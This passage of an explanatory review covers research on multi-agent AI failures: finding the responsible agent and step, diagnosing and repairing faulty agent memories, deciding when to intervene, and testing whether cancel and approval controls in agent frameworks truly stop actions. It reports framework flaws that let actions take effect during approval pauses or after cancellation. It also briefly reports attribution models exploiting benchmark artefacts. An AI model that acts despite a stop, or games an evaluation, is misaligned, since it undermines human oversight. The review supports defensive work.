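| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| Error propagation (2026) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Reading the whole trace at once worked best for finding the agent to correct. All three original methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step on the assembled teams, and barely better on the hand-built one. An engineer who relied on them would often have found the right agent but tried to correct an action that wasn't the mistake.

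### Following the error backwards

Liao and colleagues improved on this by tracing how information moved through a run. Their method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the earlier steps whose output that step used. For the travel assistant, it would go from the confirmation to the shortlist, then to the plan and its budget. A model then reads these steps in their original order and marks where an error entered and where agents passed it on or corrected it.

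A run can also fail without any agent passing on a false statement, for example when an agent repeats the same unsuccessful search until it runs out of time. The method looks for these loops separately. It ends up with at most four candidate steps, and for each one a model judges whether correcting it would have saved the run.

Removing the search for loops lowered step accuracy on the assembled teams from 50.0% to 33.3%. Removing the error tracing lowered it to 13.5% on those teams and to 1.7% on the hand-built team.

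The full method had the highest step accuracy in the comparison on both parts of Who&When, although another method, CHIEF, identified the responsible agent slightly more often on the assembled teams (68.8%). These results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Three newer open-weight models did no better with the same method. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but the researchers did not test them.

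### Recording what each agent saw

A trace often contains only what the agents wrote. If the planner's output contains "budget: 500 pounds a night", an investigator cannot tell whether the planner invented the figure, misread it or copied it from memory. The planner's input would show which of these happened and, if the figure came from memory, help the investigator find the faulty record outside the trace. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

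The TraceElephant benchmark was built to measure how much fuller traces help. It contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with each agent's instructions, incoming messages and tool results, along with a description and a working copy of the system. An investigating agent based on GPT-4o could look up any of this. In these experiments, the researchers also told it the right answer to the task or whether the finished software had passed its tests.

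| What the investigating agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full traces and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full traces nearly doubled the share of steps the investigating agent identified correctly, but it still got more than two thirds of them wrong. Rerunning steps added three percentage points. The agent chose up to three steps it suspected, reran the system up to each one, changed the input to prevent the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. It did not continue to the end, so it never learned whether the change would have made the whole run succeed.

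Early mistakes were hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the three systems. The investigating agent found 8% of the responsible steps when they fell in the first third of a run, 19% when they fell in the middle third and 52% when they fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes, such as a wrong assumption in the plan, often become visible only when something later fails. The wrong hotel budget is this kind of mistake.

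### Training a small model to help a large one

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model (fewer than 10 million parameters) on 3,208 failed runs from the TracerTraj dataset. For each step, the model combines information about what happened before, what happened afterwards and what else the same agent did. It keeps the "before" and "after" information separate because earlier steps help show whether an action was reasonable, while later ones show what damage it did.

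On 790 other runs from TracerTraj, ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. The best competing method reached 75.2% and 52.7%. ASCon was much less accurate on Who&When, which it had not been trained on, finding the right agent in 45.7% of runs and the right step in 20.1%.

ASCon was more useful on Who&When when its estimates were given to a large language model. With them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, and its agent accuracy from 58.7% to 67.4%. This is possibly because ASCon scores every step, so the right step can be near the top of its list without being first. The step accuracy of Liao and colleagues' approach works out at about 45% across all 184 runs, which is close to the 43.5% achieved with ASCon's estimates.

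Training on artificial failures carries a risk because an inserted error can leave traces that a natural mistake would not. The largest benchmark of artificial failures, *Who&When Pro* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, *Who&When Pro* replayed part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error, and kept the result only if the run then failed. The point where each failure started is therefore known, which is a great advantage over relying on expert opinion.

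*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models had learned to exploit such traces. In runs of one text-game agent, models trained on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. They had apparently learned to look for where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the auditors added more reasoning after that point, the trained models' accuracy fell by up to 99 points. A company should therefore test an attribution tool on natural failures of its own system before relying on a high benchmark score.

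### Whether the labels identify causes

Even a tool that always agreed with the experts would be only as good as their labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 runs. The experts disagreed about the responsible steps in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code.

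In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with one right answer per run have made language models look worse than they are. When they sampled several answers from a model, these covered many of the experts' different views. They recommend ranking steps by how many experts blame them, so that developers start with the mistakes everyone recognises. This is a sensible way to decide what to examine first, but a step that three experts blame may have made no difference to the outcome.

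Finding where to intervene requires running the system again. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted programming agents from intermediate points of 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. They also had four leading language models label the mistakes in these runs. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. The two newest models also labelled mistakes in successful runs, one in 8 of 10 and the other in all 10.

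This is strong evidence that a plausible-looking mistake is often not what decided the outcome, but it doesn't show that correcting the other labelled steps would have been useless. In the travel assistant example, suppose that, given the false record, the planner questions the budget 20% of the time, the searcher never does, the reviewer notices the error 60% of the time, and the booking agent notices it 10% of the time. If any of them notices, the booking turns out right.

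| Point in the run | Chance of a right booking | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 2 | 71% | – |
| After the planner copies the wrong budget | 64% | −7 points |
| After the searcher makes its shortlist | 64% | 0 |
| After the reviewer approves the plan | 10% | −54 points |
| After the non-refundable booking | 0% | −10 points |

The chance barely drops at step 2, because the false record had already made the planner likely to copy the wrong figure. Yet correcting the plan then would raise the chance from 64% to 100%. The drop compares what an agent did with what it usually does in the same situation, so it can miss mistakes that the agent makes nearly every time, and a false record in memory tends to produce mistakes of this kind.

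Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should test that claim directly. The company would restore the travel assistant to its state just before step 2, change only the budget record to 120 pounds, and let it continue with a simulated booking service. It would do the same with the record unchanged. If the bookings are usually right with the new figure and wrong with the old one, the record is the cause. Each version needs several runs because a model can act differently each time.

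A system restored to an earlier state can behave differently from the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

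The final result happened to be the same in all these cases, and the test used a fixed procedure instead of a language model, so the differences might not matter much in practice. They still show that a company should compare a replay with the original run as well as with other replays.

### When the error began in memory

A person who traces the wrong budget back to the memory still has to find out what went wrong there. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory's work into four stages: writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering from it. The paper studies assistants that remember text and images from earlier conversations.

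One such assistant gave 467 wrong answers on a benchmark. The researchers replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version, and so traced 394 of the errors to the stage where they began. All 394 became visible at the answering stage, but only 38% began there. Another 34% began at retrieval, 18% at writing and 10% at updating.

MemDoctor has the assistant's own model investigate its answers. The model lists the facts that a question requires and works backwards:

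1. If the retrieved records contain every fact but lead to a different answer, the error lies in answering.
2. If a missing fact is in a record that the search ranked too low, the error lies in retrieval.
3. If an earlier version of a record has the fact and the current one does not, the error lies in updating.
4. If no version has the fact, or all versions state it wrongly, the error lies in writing.

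The software accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in the memory. Without this check, models tend to attribute failures to the answering stage. In an earlier version, the model was given the whole memory log at once and told that its answer was wrong. It attributed 74% of 215 failures to the answering stage, and its repairs worked about as often as answering again.

To test MemDoctor on errors with a known source, the researchers planted errors in the memory or hid the right records from the search. This produced 247 wrong answers. The model had up to five attempts to correct each one, and the only feedback after a failed attempt was that the answer was still wrong.

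| Planted error | Travel assistant equivalent | Source found | Right answer recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval miss | The search does not return the right budget record | 71% | 69% |
| Omission | The record leaves out the budget | 68% | 30% |
| Distortion | The record gives a wrong budget | 57% | 67% |
| All 247 failures | | 67% | 62% |

Wrong values were the hardest to trace because answers based on them agree with the record. If the record wrongly lists 500 pounds, for example, and the assistant suggests a room at 480, the suggestion looks correct. In two thirds of the distortion cases, the model found nothing wrong until it learned that its answer was incorrect. It then usually concluded that it must have misread the record, so it blamed the answering stage. A missing value is easier to notice because no record supports the answer.

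The model recovered the right answer in more distortion cases than it correctly diagnosed, so a right answer does not prove that it found the source of the distortion.

Other records can limit the damage from a distorted one. When nothing else in memory contained the right fact, a distortion raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points compared with a harmless edit. When another record or image supported the right answer, the increase was 10 points. Jiang and colleagues think that if every record contains the same false value, finding the error probably requires a signal from outside the memory.

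The customer can provide that signal. Her message also contains the right figure, whereas the model in the experiment was told only that its answer was wrong. A company should therefore pass her exact words to whoever investigates, instead of just recording that she was dissatisfied. The experiment did not test how much this would help.

Looking for errors can also introduce new ones when nobody knows whether an answer is wrong. MemDoctor checked every answer on the benchmark without labels showing which were right. It fixed 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right answers wrong.

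### The riskiest point may be the wrong place to step in

Many oversight systems estimate the risk that an agent will fail and call for help when that risk passes a threshold. But a high risk does not mean that help would make a difference. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, propose comparing what would happen with and without the intervention. If h is everything that has happened so far and Q is the expected value of the result, including costs, the value of intervening instead of continuing is

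Q(intervene, h) − Q(continue, h).

The travel assistant shows how this differs from risk. Suppose a right booking is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and asking the customer to confirm her budget costs 0.05. Her answer puts everything right as long as the booking agent has not yet paid. With the chances from the earlier table, the values are:

| Moment | Risk of failure | Value of continuing | Value of asking her | Gain from asking |
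|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | 36% | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| After step 4 | 90% | −0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| After step 5 | 100% | −1.00 | −1.05 | −0.05 |

The risk is highest after the booking, when asking can no longer help. The best time to ask in this run is just before payment, even though the planner made its mistake three steps earlier. If the booking were refundable, asking after step 5 could still be worthwhile, although the risk score would be about the same.

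Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on simulated household tasks. They replayed an agent's run to a chosen point and tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and giving up. When the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, so a system using only the risk estimate could not distinguish these cases.

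Making one confidence score a more accurate estimate of risk did not improve the decisions based on it. The researchers' adjustment cut the score's average error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not change which situations ranked as more dangerous. Training the system to predict the result of the intervention, with everything else unchanged, reduced the average loss compared with the best available option from 0.513 to 0.094.

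They then tried this on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over whenever the system called for help.

| When GPT-5.4 took over | Share of tasks handed over | Success |
|---|---|---|
| When the risk of failure was high | 48% | 37% |
| When the system expected a handover to be worthwhile | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

Choosing by expected benefit led to more successes with fewer handovers. The advantage depends on having an intervention that works. On two sets of reasoning questions, the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer. The improvement was small, and on one set it was not clearly different from zero.

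These experiments concern when to help a single agent. To apply the idea to a chain, a company would have to compare interventions at different agents as well as at different times, which this study did not test. It would also have to consider later runs. Asking the customer before payment prevents an error in this booking, but the memory still contains the 500-pound figure, so someone would have to ask her again before every trip. Correcting the record takes about as much effort as asking her once and also benefits later bookings, provided the company also corrects what the system has already derived from the old record.

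## Repairing everything that was derived from an error

After the company corrects the customer's budget record, the system still has a summary, a shortlist and a booking plan based on the old figure. The company could wipe the assistant's memory, but that would also delete the customer's seat preferences and travel history. To repair only what depends on the false budget, the software needs a record of what each item is based on.

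### Truth maintenance and its descendants

Programs that keep such records date from the 1970s. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores each belief with its justifications, meaning the other beliefs it rests on. A belief is "in" while at least one justification holds and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the system relabels the beliefs that rested on it. Doyle later called such programs reason maintenance systems and noted that the method works for any stored information a program has computed from other information.

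Suppose an assistant believes a certain hotel suits a customer because her budget is 500 pounds. If the assistant retracts the budget, it also retracts the belief about the hotel. But if the customer has also asked for that hotel by name, the belief has a second justification and the assistant keeps it.

Database software uses the same idea for views, which are stored results such as monthly sales totals. When a sale changes, the software updates only the totals that depend on it. In *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), Kim, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to computers that an intruder had broken into. Their system, RETRO, records which actions influenced which others. To repair the computer, it reverses the direct effects of the intruder's actions and then reruns the legitimate actions they influenced. It saves work by skipping actions that the intrusion did not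 meaningfully affect, according to *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, a dissertation on RETRO.

Agent memory is harder to maintain because a model has to judge from ordinary language whether new information contradicts an old record. *PACMI* describes its method as truth maintenance for such memories and replaces "in" and "out" with four labels. If a hotel sells out, the record that it had rooms becomes "superseded", the claim that it is a good choice "needs verification", and the decision to book it becomes "historical only". When the researchers stopped these changes from spreading along the links between records, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be due to chance. The benchmark supplied the links, so the experiment does not show whether software could find them.

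### How MemoRepair works

MemoRepair, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, starts from a provenance graph. Every stored item is a node, and an arrow runs from one item to another if the system used the first to produce the second. Similarity alone does not create an arrow, so two records about hotels may have no arrow between them.

Suppose the travel assistant made a spending summary from the false budget, a shortlist from the summary, and a rule that the customer prefers five-star hotels from the budget alone. If F is the set of wrong records, the affected set is

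C(F) = F and everything reachable from F along the arrows.

Here it contains the budget record, the summary, the shortlist and the rule. The repair takes five steps:

1. The software follows the arrows to find the affected set.
2. It withdraws the whole set, so that no agent can retrieve any of it.
3. It rebuilds items from the corrected budget and unaffected records. It reruns exact calculations, has a model rewrite summaries and procedures, and removes items that it has no means of rebuilding.
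4. It validates each new version, for example by checking its format and running it on earlier tasks.
5. It republishes an item only if the item passes and every affected item it needs has passed too. The rest stay withdrawn.

Withdrawing the affected items before repairing them matters in a shared memory, because the email instance could otherwise read the old shortlist while the software was still rewriting the summary. In the tests, skipping this step cut repair time by almost half but left every affected item available until the repair ended.

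Validation needs several kinds of check. Format checks alone had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and tests on earlier tasks alone had a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks let no bad version through in the experiments, but Zhao and colleagues warn that an item can pass every check and still be wrong in a future situation.

### Choosing which items to rebuild

Rebuilding costs model calls and computing time, and some items aren't worth it. Let xᵢ be 1 if the software rebuilds item i and 0 if it leaves the item withdrawn. With wᵢ for the item's worth, cᵢ for the cost of rebuilding it and λ for the weight on cost, MemoRepair chooses the x values that maximise

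Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ) xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j.

The condition prevents the software from rebuilding a shortlist without the summary it depends on. For items the software cannot rebuild, x is fixed at 0. In this example, λ is 0.3, the value Zhao and colleagues use, and every repair has a cost of 1.

| Item | Worth | Weighted cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
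| Shortlist (needs the summary) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Five-star rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Rebuilding the summary and the shortlist gives a total of 0.6. Rebuilding the rule as well lowers the total to 0.4, and rebuilding nothing gives 0. The software therefore rebuilds the summary and the shortlist and leaves the rule withdrawn. If it evaluated each item separately, it would reject the summary and so lose the shortlist too.

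Trying every combination of thousands of items would take too long, so MemoRepair models the choice as a network of pipes. Water enters at items with a positive net value and drains out at items with a negative one. A pipe that cannot be cut connects each item to the items it needs. In the example, water flows into the shortlist, on to the summary and out. Cutting the inflow means giving up the shortlist, a loss of 0.7, while cutting the outflow means accepting the summary's loss of 0.1. The cut with the smallest total loss always gives the best selection, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

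A simpler method that picks items by their ratio of worth to cost did worse. After corrections on ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks that use online services, it restored 41.2% of the repairable items, compared with 45.1% for the exact method, and cost slightly more. Setting λ to 0 attempts every repair, and a very large λ leaves every item withdrawn. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 because more repairs beyond that point brought much smaller gains.

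### What existing memory systems leave in use

Zhao and colleagues also tested six existing memory systems: Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem. They deleted or corrected source records, or changed the tools that stored procedures relied on, and let each system update itself as it normally would. Across two benchmarks, the systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to agents. After corrections alone, the range was 76.5% to 90.1%, and at least 94% of the action records that followed still used invalidated information.

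These systems reduced the problem a little, since doing nothing leaves 100% of the material derived from an error available. But none of them has a step that withdraws what it derived from a corrected record. A company that relies on an ordinary memory product can therefore expect most summaries and cached results based on an error to survive its correction.

MemoRepair left 0% of the items derived from the error available, but this follows from its design. In the experiment it had a complete provenance graph, and it withdraws everything the graph connects to the error. Deleting all those items and rebuilding none would also leave 0% available.

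After corrections on ToolBench, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of repairable items, compared with 48.8% when the software attempted every repair, at 57% of the cost. After deletions on MemoryArena, a benchmark of long tasks that depend on memory, even attempting every repair restored only 5.5%, because most of the items needed the deleted record as an input. A correction supplies a replacement for that record, so much more of the memory can be recovered.

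The study measured effects on tasks by using a formula that counts missing and outdated items, so it doesn't show how many more tasks real agents would complete after a repair.

Some agents also keep skills in trained weights, which repairing the memory does not change. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues repaired the memory, the weights of a small trained model, or both, and scored how well the model suppressed the invalidated material. Repairing only the memory stopped agents from using any outdated items but raised the score only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Retraining alone raised the score to 85.7%, but agents still used outdated items in 83.4% of cases. Doing both raised the score to 86.4% and left no outdated items in use.

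### Gaps in the provenance graph

MemoRepair's guarantee weakens quickly when arrows are missing, because one missing arrow can hide everything beyond it. Deleting 1% of the arrows at random left 17.7% of affected items available, and deleting 5% left 61.8%. These results are close to what would happen if a single chain of 19 arrows connected each item to the error, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is about 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is about 62%. The travel assistant's shortlist is only two arrows from the budget record, so a 1% loss would hide it about 2% of the time.

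Many systems lack far more than 1% of their links. Ding and colleagues point out that condensing records into summaries may already have destroyed the information needed for a repair.

One remedy is for the agent to record which facts a conclusion depends on when it reaches that conclusion. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that publish software in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*. Suppose an agent remembers that a library passed its security check. The library uses a component signed with a certain digital key, and weeks later the user mentions that the key has been revoked. The user doesn't mention the library, so without a recorded link the agent sees only the old pass and publishes the library.

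When an agent records a verdict, the Tether system also records what the verdict depends on. Before showing the verdict to the agent, Tether follows these links through the whole memory and marks the verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed. Without the links, agents published 844 of 1,364 objects that had failed because of a dependency, compared with 4 when the links were used.

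Tether withdraws doubtful verdicts and lets the agent check them again, so no model has to rebuild them from memory. It needed 37% fewer checks than verifying every object. Withdrawing all earlier verdicts after any failure was just as safe for these objects but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

Those results depended on users stating the dependencies in the same conversation as the check. Agents published 9.4% of the objects that had failed in this way when users stated the dependencies in an earlier conversation, and 22.1% when users stated them after the check. They published 1 of 370 such objects when Tether had recorded the whole chain, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. If even one bad publication would be unacceptable, the researchers advise that the agent keep checking everything unless its links are complete.

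Even accurate links can become incomplete. Suppose the company finds one of the customer's bookings filed under another name and moves it to her account. Her yearly spending summary should now include that booking, but no link connects them because the booking was not in her account when the model wrote the summary. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a memory system that tracked only the records a model had cited missed 16.9% of the items that needed updating after ordinary changes to the records. Most of the misses involved records that had become relevant later or had dropped out of a time window. A company can avoid these misses by also storing the rule that decides which records count, such as "all bookings under this account in the past year".

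### When the rebuilt version is wrong

Finding an outdated item helps only if the system can replace it with a correct one. Xu and colleagues tested both abilities on a year of artificial emails, calendars and other records. From these, a model derived facts such as a person's employer, and lists that depended on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

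Changing such a definition makes the old list wrong even though no record has changed. One memory system detected none of these changes and gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. Another detected nearly all of them and had Qwen3.5-9B derive the items again, but only 6.7% were right. Because the scores are so similar, accuracy alone can't distinguish a system that misses changes from one that detects them but fails to update the items correctly.

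Calculations over many records were the difficult part. After ordinary changes to the records, Qwen correctly rebuilt 89.1% of the simpler facts but only 16.3% of the items based on definitions. Exact recalculation got 99.7% of those items right. None of the four open-weight models correctly rebuilt more than a quarter of them after any kind of change.

Stronger models did much better when they had all the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rebuilt 50.0% of changed definition items from a selection of records and 91.8% from every relevant record, which took up to 44,357 tokens per item. Qwen rebuilt only 7.1% even with every relevant record, so it lacked the ability to rebuild most items, not just the information.

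The model can use less compute by writing a small program once and running it whenever the records change. After ordinary changes, Qwen's programs closed about 70% of the gap between its own answers and exact recalculation. The travel assistant, for example, would calculate "about 3,000 pounds per trip" from stored prices and nights instead of asking a model to rewrite the sentence. The programs still need a check that their records exist, because some of Qwen's programs kept returning values from deleted records.

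### Keeping what has other support

An item derived from an error may still be right if something else supports it. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversations, records every episode that supports a stored fact. When a user deletes an episode, the system keeps facts that have another source and removes most of the rest. It also withholds summaries of the affected material until a model has written new ones.

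Dependency-guided rollback applies a similar test to the run that went wrong as well as to memory. Wang and colleagues developed it in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, the study that tested for recurrence with a fresh copy of the agent. They illustrate it with a customer-support agent whose summary of an order gave a refund window of 30 days. An update to the summary changed this to 45 days, and the agent repeated the mistake to the customer. The repair has four stages:

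- **Tracing.** Starting from the update that introduced the error, the software follows recorded links to later memories, claims, plans and answers. It ignores steps that merely came later. In the example it found 21 affected items.
- **Checking for independent support.** It keeps an affected claim or plan if at least one source outside the affected set supports it. Affected steps cannot vouch for each other.
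- **Quarantine.** It deletes the faulty memory. It also blocks derived memories that lack other support and repeat a telltale detail of the error, such as a number or date.
- **Selective replay.** It reruns only the steps needed to correct the latest answer, in their original order. Here it rewrote the summary with 30 days and answered again.

The support check is deliberately lenient, which can let errors through. If a plan sets both a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan. The quarantine rule can also miss errors. The summary "About 3,000 pounds per trip" doesn't contain the figure 500, so the rule would leave it active unless the software also reran the step that wrote it.

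### Right today, wrong tomorrow

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. Each repair method received the failed run, the memory and a list of the faulty records. A repair counted as successful if the new answer contained all the required facts and none of the false ones.

Lasting repair means that the answer is right after the repair and stays right in the fresh-copy test. It can be calculated as

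lasting repair = recovery × (1 − recurrence),

where recovery is the share of cases with a right answer after the repair, and recurrence is the share of those in which the error returns. For dependency-guided rollback this is 0.853 × 0.734, or about 63%.

| Method, using GPT-4o | Recovery | Recurrence | Lasting repair | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the memory and answer again | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
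| Rerun from the suspected cause, without cleaning the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 40% | 4.7 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a model judge what to delete and rerun | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Broad replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Broad replay makes the same decisions about memory as dependency-guided rollback, but it reruns every step it can, which is about three quarters of the original run, while selective replay reruns about an eighth.

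The proposed method corrected 128 answers, but the error returned in 34 of them, leaving 94 lasting repairs. The model acting as judge corrected 116 and the error returned in 14, leaving 102. Broad replay corrected 126 and the error returned in 9, leaving 117. The ranking changes when returning errors are counted because selective replay concentrates on what the present answer needs. A step that the answer doesn't need may still have written something to memory that the next conversation will use, and broad replay is more likely to rerun that step.

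Broad replay needs about four times as many model calls as the proposed method, or roughly 120 extra calls for each additional lasting repair. That may be worthwhile for a system that books hotels or issues refunds but excessive for one that suggests recipes. A company that looked only at the repaired answers would see no reason to use broad replay, since its recovery was slightly lower.

### Why stale records come back

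Most of the returning errors came from stale records. The proposed method corrected the answer in 32 of 34 such cases, but the error returned in 25 of them. In the other three groups combined, errors returned in 9 of 96 cases.

The way the researchers created these faults suggests a reason. In one of their examples, a traveller switches from economy to business class, but the update fails, so the old preference stays active and the memory never receives the new one. Deleting the old preference then leaves the memory with neither. The agent may still answer correctly because the traveller's message is in the conversation, but a fresh copy has only the memory. The study counts this omission failure, described earlier, as recurrence.

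Broad replay reruns everything, including the failed update, so the agent gets another chance to store the new preference. A total of 9 errors returned after broad replay across all fault types, which fits this explanation.

The results also depend on the model. With the same selective method, errors returned in only 10 of 110 corrected cases with Gemini-3.6-Flash and 6 of 99 with Qwen3.6-27B. Its lasting repair rate was 67% with Gemini and 62% with Qwen, compared with 66% and 49% for the model acting as judge. So the judge did better only with GPT-4o, by 8 cases in a single run. Broad replay's lead of 23 cases is harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers tested broad replay only with GPT-4o.

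A company might therefore use broad replay only for stale records. If replaying those cases takes as many calls as replaying the average case, the whole set of 150 would need about 10 calls per case, close to what the judge uses. Nobody has tested this combination, and the company would have to recognise a stale record before starting the repair.

### How far the evidence goes

The 50-case transfer test used different tasks, mostly finding buttons and following procedures on web pages. Forty-five cases involved two to four false memories. In one of these, a wrong button label appeared in a raw observation, in a statement derived from it and in a short saved answer. The selective method corrected 68% of answers, compared with 54% for rerunning from the suspected cause and 26% for the model acting as judge. Few errors returned, so it also had the highest rate of lasting repair, at 64%. But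 nearly all the faults were planted false values, so this test provides little evidence about stale records.

Neither test provides much evidence about cleaning up derived memories. In the 150 cases, the software considered 143 derived memories for quarantine, found other support for 141 and quarantined none. The measured benefit came mainly from deleting the known faulty records and rerunning the steps that had produced them. A harder test would use summaries and rules whose only support is the error, like the five-star rule.

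The researchers also identified the faulty records for every method in advance, so the experiments did not test the difficult work of finding them. They planted the faults and kept only cases where a fault changed the final answer and had some further effect, so the results do not show how often repairs would work on errors that arise naturally. The agent recorded its sources throughout. If some of those links had been missing, part of the damage could have been hidden. The researchers ran each configuration once.

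Replay can also repeat a step's real-world effects, a risk the experiments avoided by using tools that could be reset. If the travel company reruns the booking step to test a repaired plan, it may make a second reservation while the first is still active. The step needs a simulated booking service, or one that recognises a repeated request and does not book again.

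## Stopping agents and subagents that are already running

Tracing an error and replaying the affected steps can take minutes or hours. A customer who sees that her assistant is about to book a room at 480 pounds needs the booking agent to stop right away, and the repair can wait. A stop is the easiest correction to express, because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. It is also the most urgent, and it loses much of its value if it arrives late or reaches only part of the system.

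### The path of a stop

If the customer presses "Cancel" in the chat, the cancellation has to pass from the button to the main agent, then to its subagents and their tools, and sometimes to the hotel. Something can keep running at any stage.

| How far the stop has got | What can still go on |
|---|---|
| The chat window | The task on the company's server, if the button only closes the display |
| The main agent | The agent's own work, if it reads the stop as a message and decides to finish first |
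| The subagents | Any subagent that nobody has told |
| The tool calls | A reservation request that a tool has already begun to send |
| The outside world | The reservation itself, which the hotel keeps whatever happens to the agents |

A server can discard the output of an abandoned plan, as RETIRE does, but this happens earlier on this path and cannot recall a request that has already been sent.

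### Four conditions for a stop

Most frameworks for building agents let a person approve or reject an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examines whether these controls do what their names suggest. The paper sets four conditions for the actions under such a control:

1. While a run waits for a person's approval, none of these actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
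3. When a run resumes after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when the tool hands over an email for delivery. An agent may therefore continue computing after a stop, as long as none of its actions takes effect. The conditions also set no deadline for the person, so an action could wait for approval indefinitely.

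Framework developers have not formally promised any of this. Khan infers the conditions from the frameworks' documentation and from what people reasonably expect. Khan leaves open whether each breach is a bug or a design choice, but the result for the customer is the same either way.

### Six frameworks tested without a model

Khan built very small workflows in six open-source frameworks, using ordinary program functions in place of a language model, so any failure came from the framework and not from a model's choices. Each tool wrote a line to a log when its action took effect.

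| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Step ran twice on resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
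| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the error appeared only afterwards |

The failure during approval pauses is the most serious. Suppose the travel assistant asks the customer to approve the trip and sends the hotel reservation in the same step. The framework pauses the branch that requests approval but lets the other branch finish, and it cannot receive her answer until the whole step is complete. By then the reservation exists, so refusing has no effect, however quickly she answers.

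In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions placed after the approval on the same path ran, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore avoid it in LangGraph by putting the reservation after the approval. This is harder in the OpenAI Agents SDK, where a model can choose to make several tool calls in one turn.

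LangGraph's documentation says that it restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If the step charged a deposit before asking for approval, it charges a second deposit once the customer approves. Three of the other frameworks keep the results of finished work and don't repeat it.

The late effects after cancellation mostly came from tools running on a worker thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the main part. Cancelling made the main part stop waiting for the tool, but the tool kept running. Python tools written to be interruptible stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them, but equivalent JavaScript code did not. Whether a "Cancel" button works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote a single tool.

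The OpenAI Agents SDK shows that better designs are possible. It rejects a time limit for any tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem before anyone relies on the limit. Khan also tested Temporal, which runs long processes and records completed steps. Temporal didn't repeat finished actions, but it still ran a parallel action while waiting for approval.

### How often models trigger the failure

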